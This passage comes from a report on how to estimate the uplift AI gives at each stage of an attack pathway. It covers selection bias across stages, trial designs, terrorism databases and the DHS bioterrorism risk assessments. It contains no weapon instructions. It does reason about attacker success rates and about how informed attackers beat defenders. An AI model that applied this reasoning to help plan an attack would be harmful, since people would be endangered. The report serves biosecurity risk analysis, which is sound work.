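One explanation is that parents matter less as their children get older. The economists Cameron and Heckman (1998), in *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, objected that this explanation rests on arbitrary assumptions about how unobserved traits are distributed. Another possible explanation is selection, because more able and motivated people go further in school (Cameron and Heckman, 2001).

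Holm and Jæger (2008), in *Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models*, explain how selection could make the effect of family background appear to fade. A child of poorly educated parents who finishes high school probably has some other advantage, such as unusual ability or motivation. Children of highly educated parents often finish without one. Among those who finish, the less privileged are therefore more able on average, which offsets part of the effect of parents' education on getting into college.

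AI access could play the same role as having educated parents. Suppose AI raises weak actors' chance at stage one from 5% to 30%, as before, and also raises everyone's chance at stage two by a fifth. With AI, 14% of those who reach stage two pass it, compared with 29% without AI (own calculation). Comparing these rates would suggest that AI halves success at stage two, even though it helps every actor there.

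Holm and Jæger also describe a bias in the opposite direction. People who pass a stage tend to be more alike in their unobserved traits than everyone who attempted it. The usual statistical models measure effects relative to that unobserved variation, so when the variation shrinks, the same effect looks larger. Researchers usually can't separate the two biases.

Attempts to correct for selection have given mixed results. When Holm and Jæger pooled data from the United States, the United Kingdom and Denmark, background mattered about equally at both transitions they studied. When they analysed each country separately, its effect still declined, but the samples were too small to measure the selection well. Without assumptions about how unobserved traits are distributed, their data fitted a declining effect and a constant one equally well. *Waning Coefficients?* reanalyses the 1973 survey with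 a correction for selection and finds no decline in the effects of father's status or mother's schooling. In *The consequences of unobserved heterogeneity in a sequential logit model*, Buis (2011) found that the decline in the effect of father's education was quite sensitive to assumptions about unobserved differences.

A direct test went against the selection explanation. Smith, Grodsky and Warren (2019), in *Late-Stage Educational Inequality*, followed Americans who were in 10th grade in 1980 and controlled for their noncognitive skills. If selection on these skills had caused the effect of background to fade across transitions, the control should have made that effect steadier, but it didn't. Selection on some other trait could still be responsible.

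Selection can make a real effect appear to fade, but nobody has settled how much of the fading in school records it explains. Better statistics alone won't answer that question. According to *Values and limitations of statistical models*, every statistical solution needs additional data or assumptions.

### What a trial can identify after stage one

A trial can assign AI access at random, so that AI users and controls start out equally able on average, but the AI users and controls who reach stage two may differ in average ability. *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* (Vikström, Ridder and Weidner, 2018) proves that randomising at the start is enough to determine the average effect of a treatment only in the first period. For later periods, the data alone give a range for the effect.

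For an attack pathway, we want to know how much AI changes stage-two success among actors who pass stage one with AI. A trial shows how these actors do at stage two with AI, but not how they would do there without it, because a different set of people passes stage one in the control group.

Suppose 90 of every 100 people pass stage one with AI and 80 pass without it, and 60% of those who pass stage one also pass stage two in either case. AI then seems to make no difference at stage two. Considering the same 100 people under both conditions gives the range of possible effects (own calculation).

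Without AI, 48 people pass both stages. Ten people fail stage one with AI, so at least 38 of those 48 are among the 90 who pass it. At least 42% of the 90 would therefore pass stage two without AI.

Without AI, another 32 people pass stage one but fail stage two. Again, at most ten of them are missing from the 90, so at least 22 of the 90 would fail stage two without AI. That leaves at most 68 who would pass, or 76%.

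The 90's pass rate at stage two was 60% with AI, and would have been between 42% and 76% without it. AI's effect on them is therefore between a loss of 16 percentage points and a gain of 18, and a larger trial wouldn't narrow this range.

The range widens as fewer people pass stage one. If the shares passing with and without AI add up to 100% or less, the two groups might not overlap at all, so the control group's results can't show how the AI group would have done without AI. In the example with 100 strong and 900 weak actors, 32% pass stage one with AI and 9.5% without. Even with unlimited participants, AI's effect at stage two could be anything from a loss of 88 percentage points to a gain of 12 (own calculation).

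The Active Site trial narrows the possible effect of AI on task 4 a little more, because more than half of each group passed task 2 (69% of AI users and 55% of controls). Among those who passed task 2, 26% of the AI users and 21% of the controls also passed task 4. For the AI users who passed task 2, AI could still have changed the task 4 pass rate by anything from a drop of 56 percentage points to a rise of 26, even before accounting for chance (own calculation).

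Vikström and colleagues narrow the range by adding assumptions. In the 100-person example, one pair of assumptions implies that everyone who passes stage one without AI would also pass it with AI. The 90 who pass with AI then include all 80 who pass without it, and only the other ten's stage-two results without AI are unknown. Between 48 and 58 of the 90 would pass stage two without AI, so AI's effect lies between a loss of 4 percentage points and a gain of 7. A further assumption is that the ten who need AI to pass stage one would do no better at stage two without it than the other 80. At most six of the ten would then pass without AI, so AI's effect lies between zero and a gain of 7 points (own calculation).

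The further assumption is a form of shared ability and seems reasonable for most pathways. The claim that AI never causes anyone to fail stage one who would otherwise have passed is less likely to hold, since the AI models in the Active Site trial sometimes gave participants wrong advice.

Vikström and colleagues tried their method on a 1980s experiment in which Illinois offered unemployed people $500 if they found a job within 11 weeks and kept it for four months. In the first two weeks, the offer raised the share finding work by 2.3 percentage points. Assuming only randomisation, the effect in weeks three and four could have been anywhere from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 9.4, and in weeks 19 and 20 anywhere from a loss of 94 to a gain of 5. With all the extra assumptions, the range for weeks three and four narrowed to a gain of 1.4 to 3.8 points. The experiment had about 4,000 people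 in each group, so sampling error added little to these ranges.

Selection between stages doesn't bias estimates of AI's effect on the whole pathway, because a trial can still compare the share of all AI users who finish with the share of all controls who finish. The ratios of AI users' conditional success rates to controls' also multiply to the correct end-to-end uplift. When AI helps weak actors at stage one and everyone at stage two, the ratios for the three stages are 3.37, 0.50 and 0.74, and their product is the true uplift of 1.25 (own calculation). But the last two ratios aren't AI's effects at those stages, and a policymaker who read them that way would think AI lowers success there.

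Researchers could measure AI's effect at stage two by letting everyone attempt stage one without AI, then giving AI to a random half of those who pass. This would measure the effect only on people who can pass stage one unaided, leaving out those who would need AI to get that far.

### Who gains from AI

There is indirect evidence that AI raises novices' scores on computer-based biology tasks by a larger factor than experts' scores. Zhang and colleagues gave AI only to novices, so they couldn't compare the two groups' gains, but on some tests experts' scores without AI were too high for them to gain by as large a factor. On one test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, a factor of 5.4. Experts scored 22.2% without AI, so even a perfect score would be only 4.5 times as high. On another test, novices' scores rose by a factor of 4.0, and experts' scores could have risen by a factor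 of 3.2 at most (own calculation). Multiplying uplifts from tests like these would probably overstate AI's effect on a population that includes experts.

AI alone outperformed novices using AI on many of the tests. If everyone handed such a task to the AI, they would all succeed at the same rate, and the task would no longer filter out weak actors. Zhang and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to physical laboratories.

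In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues found no trait that clearly changed AI's effect on task 2, but their test compared odds, and an equal effect on odds gives weaker participants a larger relative gain in their chance of success. If AI multiplied everyone's odds by 1.8, about the average in the trial, a participant with a 30% chance would rise to 44%, a factor of 1.45, and one with an 80% chance would rise to 88%, a factor of 1.10 (own calculation). AI users also led at almost every intermediate step without finishing the core sequence more often. This would happen if AI mainly helped weaker participants through the early steps, but bad advice on task 3 could have produced the same pattern.

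The clearest comparison of stronger and weaker users comes from office work. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without AI, and 0.139 higher with it.

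A gap in test scores can be roughly converted into a ratio of success rates. The conversion here assumes that scores in every group follow bell curves of the same width, and that success requires a score that 5% of the less educated reach without AI. AI would then raise the success rate of the less educated from 5% to 34%, a factor of about 6.9, and that of the more educated from 14% to 40%, a factor of about 2.9 (own calculation).

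Participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. The less educated kept a small part of their gain but scored 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated people who had also used AI. Someone who gets through one stage because of AI help may therefore fall behind again at the next stage without it. The follow-up came minutes later and concerned the same problem, so it is weak evidence about performance on a different task months later.

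Cruces and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on which software developers gain most from AI. In three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. In an analysis of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and colleagues, the gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of any for beginners.

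The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, and more skilled users tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. In a field experiment that fits this pattern, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs AI business advice, and those who had been doing well gained while those who had been doing badly lost.

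An attack pathway contains both well-defined and open-ended tasks. Suppose AI raises weak actors' success rate from 5% to 15% at two well-defined stages, and strong actors' from 50% to 80% at a third, open-ended stage. Multiplying the stage uplifts gives 5.0, but the true uplift is 1.7 (own calculation). Helping weak actors adds little to the overall uplift because the help doesn't extend to the last stage.

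Skill with AI may itself become a form of shared ability, so AI could create differences between actors who would be identical without it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Skill at getting good answers from AI and checking them predicted who gained from it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Suppose all actors have a 20% chance at each of three stages, and AI doubles it for the half who use AI well. Multiplying the average uplift of 1.5 at each stage gives 3.4, but the true uplift is 4.5 because the same people gain at every stage (own calculation).

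Who gains from AI also depends on who uses it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment among customer-service agents at Alibaba, in which usage was 39.3% among the weakest fifth of agents and 18.3% among the strongest. If AI doubled success whenever an agent used it, access would multiply success by 1.39 for the weakest and 1.18 for the strongest (own calculation). A trial that trains everyone to use AI could fail to show this difference.

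These studies may not generalize to attackers. Companies hire people suited to the job, so studies of employees usually compare fairly similar workers, whereas potential attackers range from amateurs to states. Most of the tasks were also short, and people who failed one could still attempt the next.

AI's effect on who reaches the later stages may also change as AI improves. Cruces and colleagues describe a model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality between workers can rise and then fall, or the reverse, as AI becomes more capable. In the population of 1,000, an AI system that only strong actors could use well might raise their chance of success at every stage to 80%, and the expected number of successes from 12.6 to 51. If a later system also raised the 900 weak actors to 80%, the expected number would rise to 512 (own calculation).

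## Which actors a stage success rate describes

A stage success rate is the share of a group of actors who succeed at that stage, and an analyst can't use it without knowing which group it describes. In the earlier example of 100 strong and 900 weak actors, the rate at stage two is 9.5% for all actors, 29% for those who passed stage one and 7.5% for those who failed it (own calculation). Published rates seldom come with a description of the group, and the best available evidence often mixes rates for different groups.

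### Righetti's sources for operational success

No direct data exist on how often lone attackers who can do the laboratory work would also succeed in the real world. Righetti therefore collected rates from terrorism records, other crimes, a manual of human error rates and a survey. The table shows this report's classification of whom each rate describes.

| Source | Success rate | Who is counted | Kind of rate |
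|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates for unfamiliar, complex tasks | About 25% over four tasks | People in general | Product of marginal rates |
| Database of violent non-state actors | 263 of 581 (45%) | Recorded attempts to get an unconventional weapon | Neither |
| Same database, individuals only | 21 of 82 (26%) | Recorded attempts by individuals | Neither |
| Same database, individuals seeking biological agents | 10 of 48 (21%) | Recorded attempts of this kind | Neither |
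| Time from first preparation to arrest | 80% last over a year | Lone attackers whom police arrested | Neither |
| Terrorist attacks that killed anyone | 25% in Europe, 11% in the US | Recorded attacks | Conditional, but for other pathways |
| Plots to kill a US president | 2 of 32 (6%) | Recorded plots | Neither |
| Sophisticated heists | 18 of 23 (78%) | Heists that researchers chose to study | Neither |
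| Forecasting survey | 1% to 10% | Any science graduate | Marginal, for one step |

The database is the most relevant source, but it counts an attempt as a success only if the actor acquired a weapon. Some who failed probably lacked the technical skill to make one. Righetti's model already has a separate laboratory rate, so multiplying that rate by the database rate counts technical failure twice. If half of the 48 individuals could never have managed the technical work, the success rate among the other half was 42% (10 of 24), compared with 21% for all 48 (own calculation).

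Narrowing the database from 581 attempts to 48 makes the actors more relevant but leaves only ten successes, so the 95% interval around the 21% success rate is wide, from about 12% to 34% (own calculation). The smaller set is also defined by whether actors worked alone on a biological weapon, when the relevant trait is the ability to make one.

The survey rate is marginal, because the question was about any science graduate, not one who had passed the laboratory stage, so Righetti treats it as a lower bound. But the question covered only one operational step, obtaining an essential material, and the share of people who complete every step can't exceed the share who complete one. The survey rate could therefore be above or below the rate that should be used in the model.

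Rates from other crimes have less obvious problems. Everyone in the study of time to arrest was arrested, so the 80% describes how long people went before arrest, not how many got away. The share of attacks that killed someone is conditional on the attackers having already planned an attack and found a weapon. But most of them used guns or explosives, and getting a gun selects for very different people than finishing months of laboratory work does. Righetti suspects that the 23 heist cases were partly selected for success.

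Righetti labels most of these figures as upper or lower bounds instead of averaging them, which is sensible given how different they are. Righetti then starts from a rate of about 20% for "the general novice population" and adjusts it upward for people who have passed the laboratory stage. But the 20% matches the database figure, which doesn't describe the general population.

### Failures that nobody recorded

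Plot databases record people whom somebody noticed, so they mostly miss those who give up early. Righetti notes that databases probably favour successes for this reason. US state and local authorities don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop, so even a plot that police discover may never become public.

The size of the bias depends on how much likelier successes are to be recorded than failures:

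recorded odds of success = true odds × (share of successes recorded / share of failures recorded)

If the database includes every success by an individual seeking a biological agent but only a quarter of the failures, the 38 recorded failures represent 152 actual ones, and the true success rate is 10 of 162, or 6%, instead of 21%. An even larger share of failures could be missing. Public records contain about eight US incidents this century involving the poison ricin, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. If the database similarly recorded only one in 30 failures, the success rate would be below 1% (own calculation).

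Records can also understate the success rate. Avoiding detection is part of operational success, so someone who acquires a weapon, never uses it and is never caught counts as a success, but the database misses them. If the database held every failure but only half of the successes, the true rate would be 20 of 58, or 34% (own calculation). The usual assumption that records miss more failures than successes seems right for amateurs who give up early. It is less safe for careful actors, who are most likely to reach the late stages.

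### Counting selection twice

If the records leave out people who gave up early, the people who remain are already a selected group. They had enough persistence to try to buy materials, or enough money to attract a supplier's attention. Their success rate is therefore partly conditional on traits like these before the analyst conditions on anything.

An analyst who mistakes such a rate for a marginal one will adjust it for selection that it already reflects. In the example of 100 strong and 900 weak actors, selection at stage one raises the success rate at stage two from 9.5% to 29%, which multiplies the odds of success by 3.8. If the records contain only actors who passed stage one, the stage-two success rate in them will be 29%, which is the correct conditional rate. An analyst who thinks this rate applies to all actors and multiplies the odds by 3.8 again will get 61%, about twice the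 true figure (own calculation).

The individuals in Righetti's database had started on a plot, but most hadn't shown that they could do the laboratory work, so their success rate probably needs some upward adjustment, though less than a rate for the general population would. The missing failures call for a downward adjustment, and the technical failures that the model counts elsewhere call for an upward one. Nobody has measured the size of any of these adjustments, so it is hard to say whether Righetti's final upward adjustment is too large, but the reason given for it applies fully only to the survey.

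A better procedure would be to adjust each source separately and compare them only when they all describe people who have passed the laboratory stage. In the normal-threshold model, the latent correlation of 0.32 raises an operational rate from 20% to 50%. The same correlation would raise the survey's rate from 10% to 33%, and would raise a rate of 1% to 6% (own calculation). The database rate would get a smaller correction for selection. An analyst who averages the sources first has to apply a single correction to a mixture of populations that need different ones.

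### What a study measures

Experiments have an advantage over records because the researcher decides who attempts each stage. Even so, two studies of the same late stage can produce different rates without a mistake in either.

A study that gives every volunteer the finished inputs for stage two measures the marginal success rate at that stage. It uses every participant, and random assignment of AI keeps the two arms comparable. The conditional rate can be measured by admitting only people who passed stage one. But if 10% pass, the other 90% provide no data on stage two, and if some participants used AI at stage one, the arms are no longer comparable.

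Even at the first stage, a study and a model can describe different populations because some people give up sooner than others. In Righetti's scenario of strong AI help, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. The model therefore raises the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. That rate applies to everyone who would try for at least a month, but Righetti estimates that only 32% of them would last three months. If AI helped only those who lasted that long, and raised their success rate by 10 percentage points, the rate for the whole population would rise by about 3 points (own calculation). The 10-point increase could still be right if AI also helped people succeed in less than three months, encouraged people to continue, or raised the success rate of the most persistent by more than 10 points.

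### A trial that gives both rates

One trial can measure both rates if some participants who fail stage one still attempt stage two. The researchers randomly assign access to AI for stage one and record who passes. They then give the inputs for stage two to a random subset of those who failed, who attempt it along with those who passed. Before stage two begins, the researchers randomly assign access to AI again within each group, regardless of who had it before.

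Suppose 800 people take part. Half are strong, with a 60% chance of success at each of two stages, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. AI raises a weak person's chance to 40% at any stage where they have access to it, and doesn't change a strong person's chance. The table gives the expected results (own calculation).

| Group after stage one | People | Stage two without AI | Stage two with AI | What the group identifies |
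|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, passed | 160 | 50% | 55% | Conditional rates for people who got through unaided |
| No AI, failed | 240 | 33% | 47% | The missing part of the marginal rates |
| AI, passed | 200 | 44% | 52% | Conditional rates for people who got through with AI |
| AI, failed | 200 | 36% | 48% | The missing part of the marginal rates |

The marginal rate without AI is the average of the passers' and failers' rates, weighted by their original proportions. For those who had no AI at stage one, it is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 33%, or 40%. If only a third of the failers received inputs, each of them would count as three people in this average. The difference between 50% and 33% also directly measures dependence between the stages, since nobody in either group had AI.

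An ordinary trial, in which people keep the same access throughout, would show only that 50% pass stage two without AI and 52% pass with it, so AI would appear to add 2 points. Randomising people again before stage two shows that AI adds 8 points for those who passed stage one with AI, and 5 for those who passed without it. The ordinary trial could only put bounds on the 8-point effect. Both trials give the right end-to-end success rates, 20% without AI and 26% with it (own calculation).

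Three problems could bias the results. People who expect to receive the inputs anyway may not try hard at stage one, so the researchers should keep the draw secret until that stage is over. Supplied inputs may also be better than the ones participants made, which would make those who failed look more capable than they are. The researchers can check for this by also giving supplied inputs to a random half of those who passed. Finally, if people who fail drop out, those who stay will be unusually persistent and the marginal rate will be too high.

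The trial's small size is the larger obstacle. If each half of stage two had 80 people who passed stage one without AI, the estimate of AI's 5-point effect would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect, nearly 8,000 people would have to start without AI. The trial is better suited to measuring dependence between stages. If everyone who failed stage one received inputs, the 17-point difference between those who passed and those who failed would have a margin of error of about 14 points (own calculation).

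### The US bioterrorism risk assessments

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had no such trials for its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk, which aimed to rank 28 biological agents, so it asked experts for the stage probabilities. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes an event tree with 17 stages, from how often a terrorist group starts an attack to whether anyone detects the release. Each agent required at least 5,448 probabilities. The experts gave a range for each one, and a computer drew 500 sets of values from the ranges.

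The tree's design followed the chain rule by allowing each probability to depend on earlier outcomes. The Council's list of dependencies shows that ten of the 16 later stages depended on the first, which had four categories for how often a group would attack. Authorities could stop a plot during acquisition, production, transport or the attack, but the chance of stopping it during production or the attack did not depend on any earlier stage.

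Any group still active at the production stage had already evaded the authorities during acquisition. An expert could have allowed for this by considering only such groups, but still had to give one number for all of them, however careful or careless. If the experts pictured a typical group, the error could be considerable. Suppose half of all groups have a 90% chance of evading the authorities at each of the four points and half have a 50% chance. Using the average of 70% at every point implies that 24% of groups would get through, but 36% would (own calculation).

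The Council's 2008 critique discussed dependence, but mostly between the branches of a split rather than between a group's success at one stage and its success at the next. If a tree splits into several branches, their probabilities must add up to one. According to an appendix from the National Academies, when there are two branches, an expert's uncertainty about one fixes the uncertainty about the other, so asking about them separately can produce contradictory answers. In a rebuttal of the draft, DHS (2008) replied that its method broke every split into a series of two-way choices, which guaranteed the right total.

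The committee recommended replacing each range of probabilities with its average. Wilson and Pollock's *Computational Example Illustrating the Replacement of a Joint Distribution of Arc Probabilities* shows that this leaves the overall risk distribution of a small tree almost unchanged. The simplification works there because Wilson and Pollock draw the probabilities at successive stages independently. It would fail if experts were unsure how capable terrorists are, because that uncertainty links the stages, just as uncertainty about an AI system's capability does. For example, terrorists might be equally likely to be weak, with a 1% success rate at each of two stages, or strong, with a 19% rate at each. Multiplying the average rates gives 1%, but the expected rate of success at both stages is 1.8% (own calculation). DHS opposed the simplification for another reason, that decision-makers need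 to see how uncertain the estimates are.

The committee's main objection was that DHS treated terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities. It wanted models in which terrorists adapt, observing the defences and choosing what serves their goals, so that the probability of each choice would be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had fixed this and other faults. The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, argued in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that treating these choices as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

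DHS answered that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It also thought the committee's alternative was unrealistic, because the alternative assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, which the government's own models couldn't always predict. This second reply is a good one, but the first leaves the same difficulty as Righetti's database. If the analysts' probabilities already include some unknown amount of adaptation, anyone who adds a model of terrorists' choices may count that adaptation twice.

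DHS had also commissioned a poll of risk experts from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, which found disagreement about the committee's position. In 2010 Ezell and colleagues published a fuller defence of the older approach. They estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and its consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism doesn't differ fundamentally from natural hazards or engineering failures in this respect.

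Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, and Tony Cox disagreed. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) mention that the formula ignores correlations between its factors, but they concentrate on the phrase "given that it occurs". An attacker's chance of success may vary from day to day, and the attacker may wait until it reaches some minimum. If every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely on a given day, an attack on a random day succeeds half the time. An attacker who waits for at least 50% succeeds 75% of the time, and one who waits for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time (own calculation). An expert who estimates the success rate without knowing how patient the attacker is could defend any of these numbers. This selection is among occasions, so it would occur even if all attackers were equally able.

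Brown and Cox also show how this can mislead a defender. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. Guarding against one plan would save 900,000 of them if the attacker used that plan, while guarding partly against both would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used. A defender who relies on the published odds would expect the attacker to choose B and would guard only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Guarding against both plans then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for guarding only against B.

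In that example, B has a 60% chance of success for an attacker who hasn't investigated it. B always succeeds for attackers who have investigated it and still choose it, and the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% (own calculation), although neither plan has become easier. A defender who kept using the 60% would be applying a rate for uninformed attackers to informed ones.
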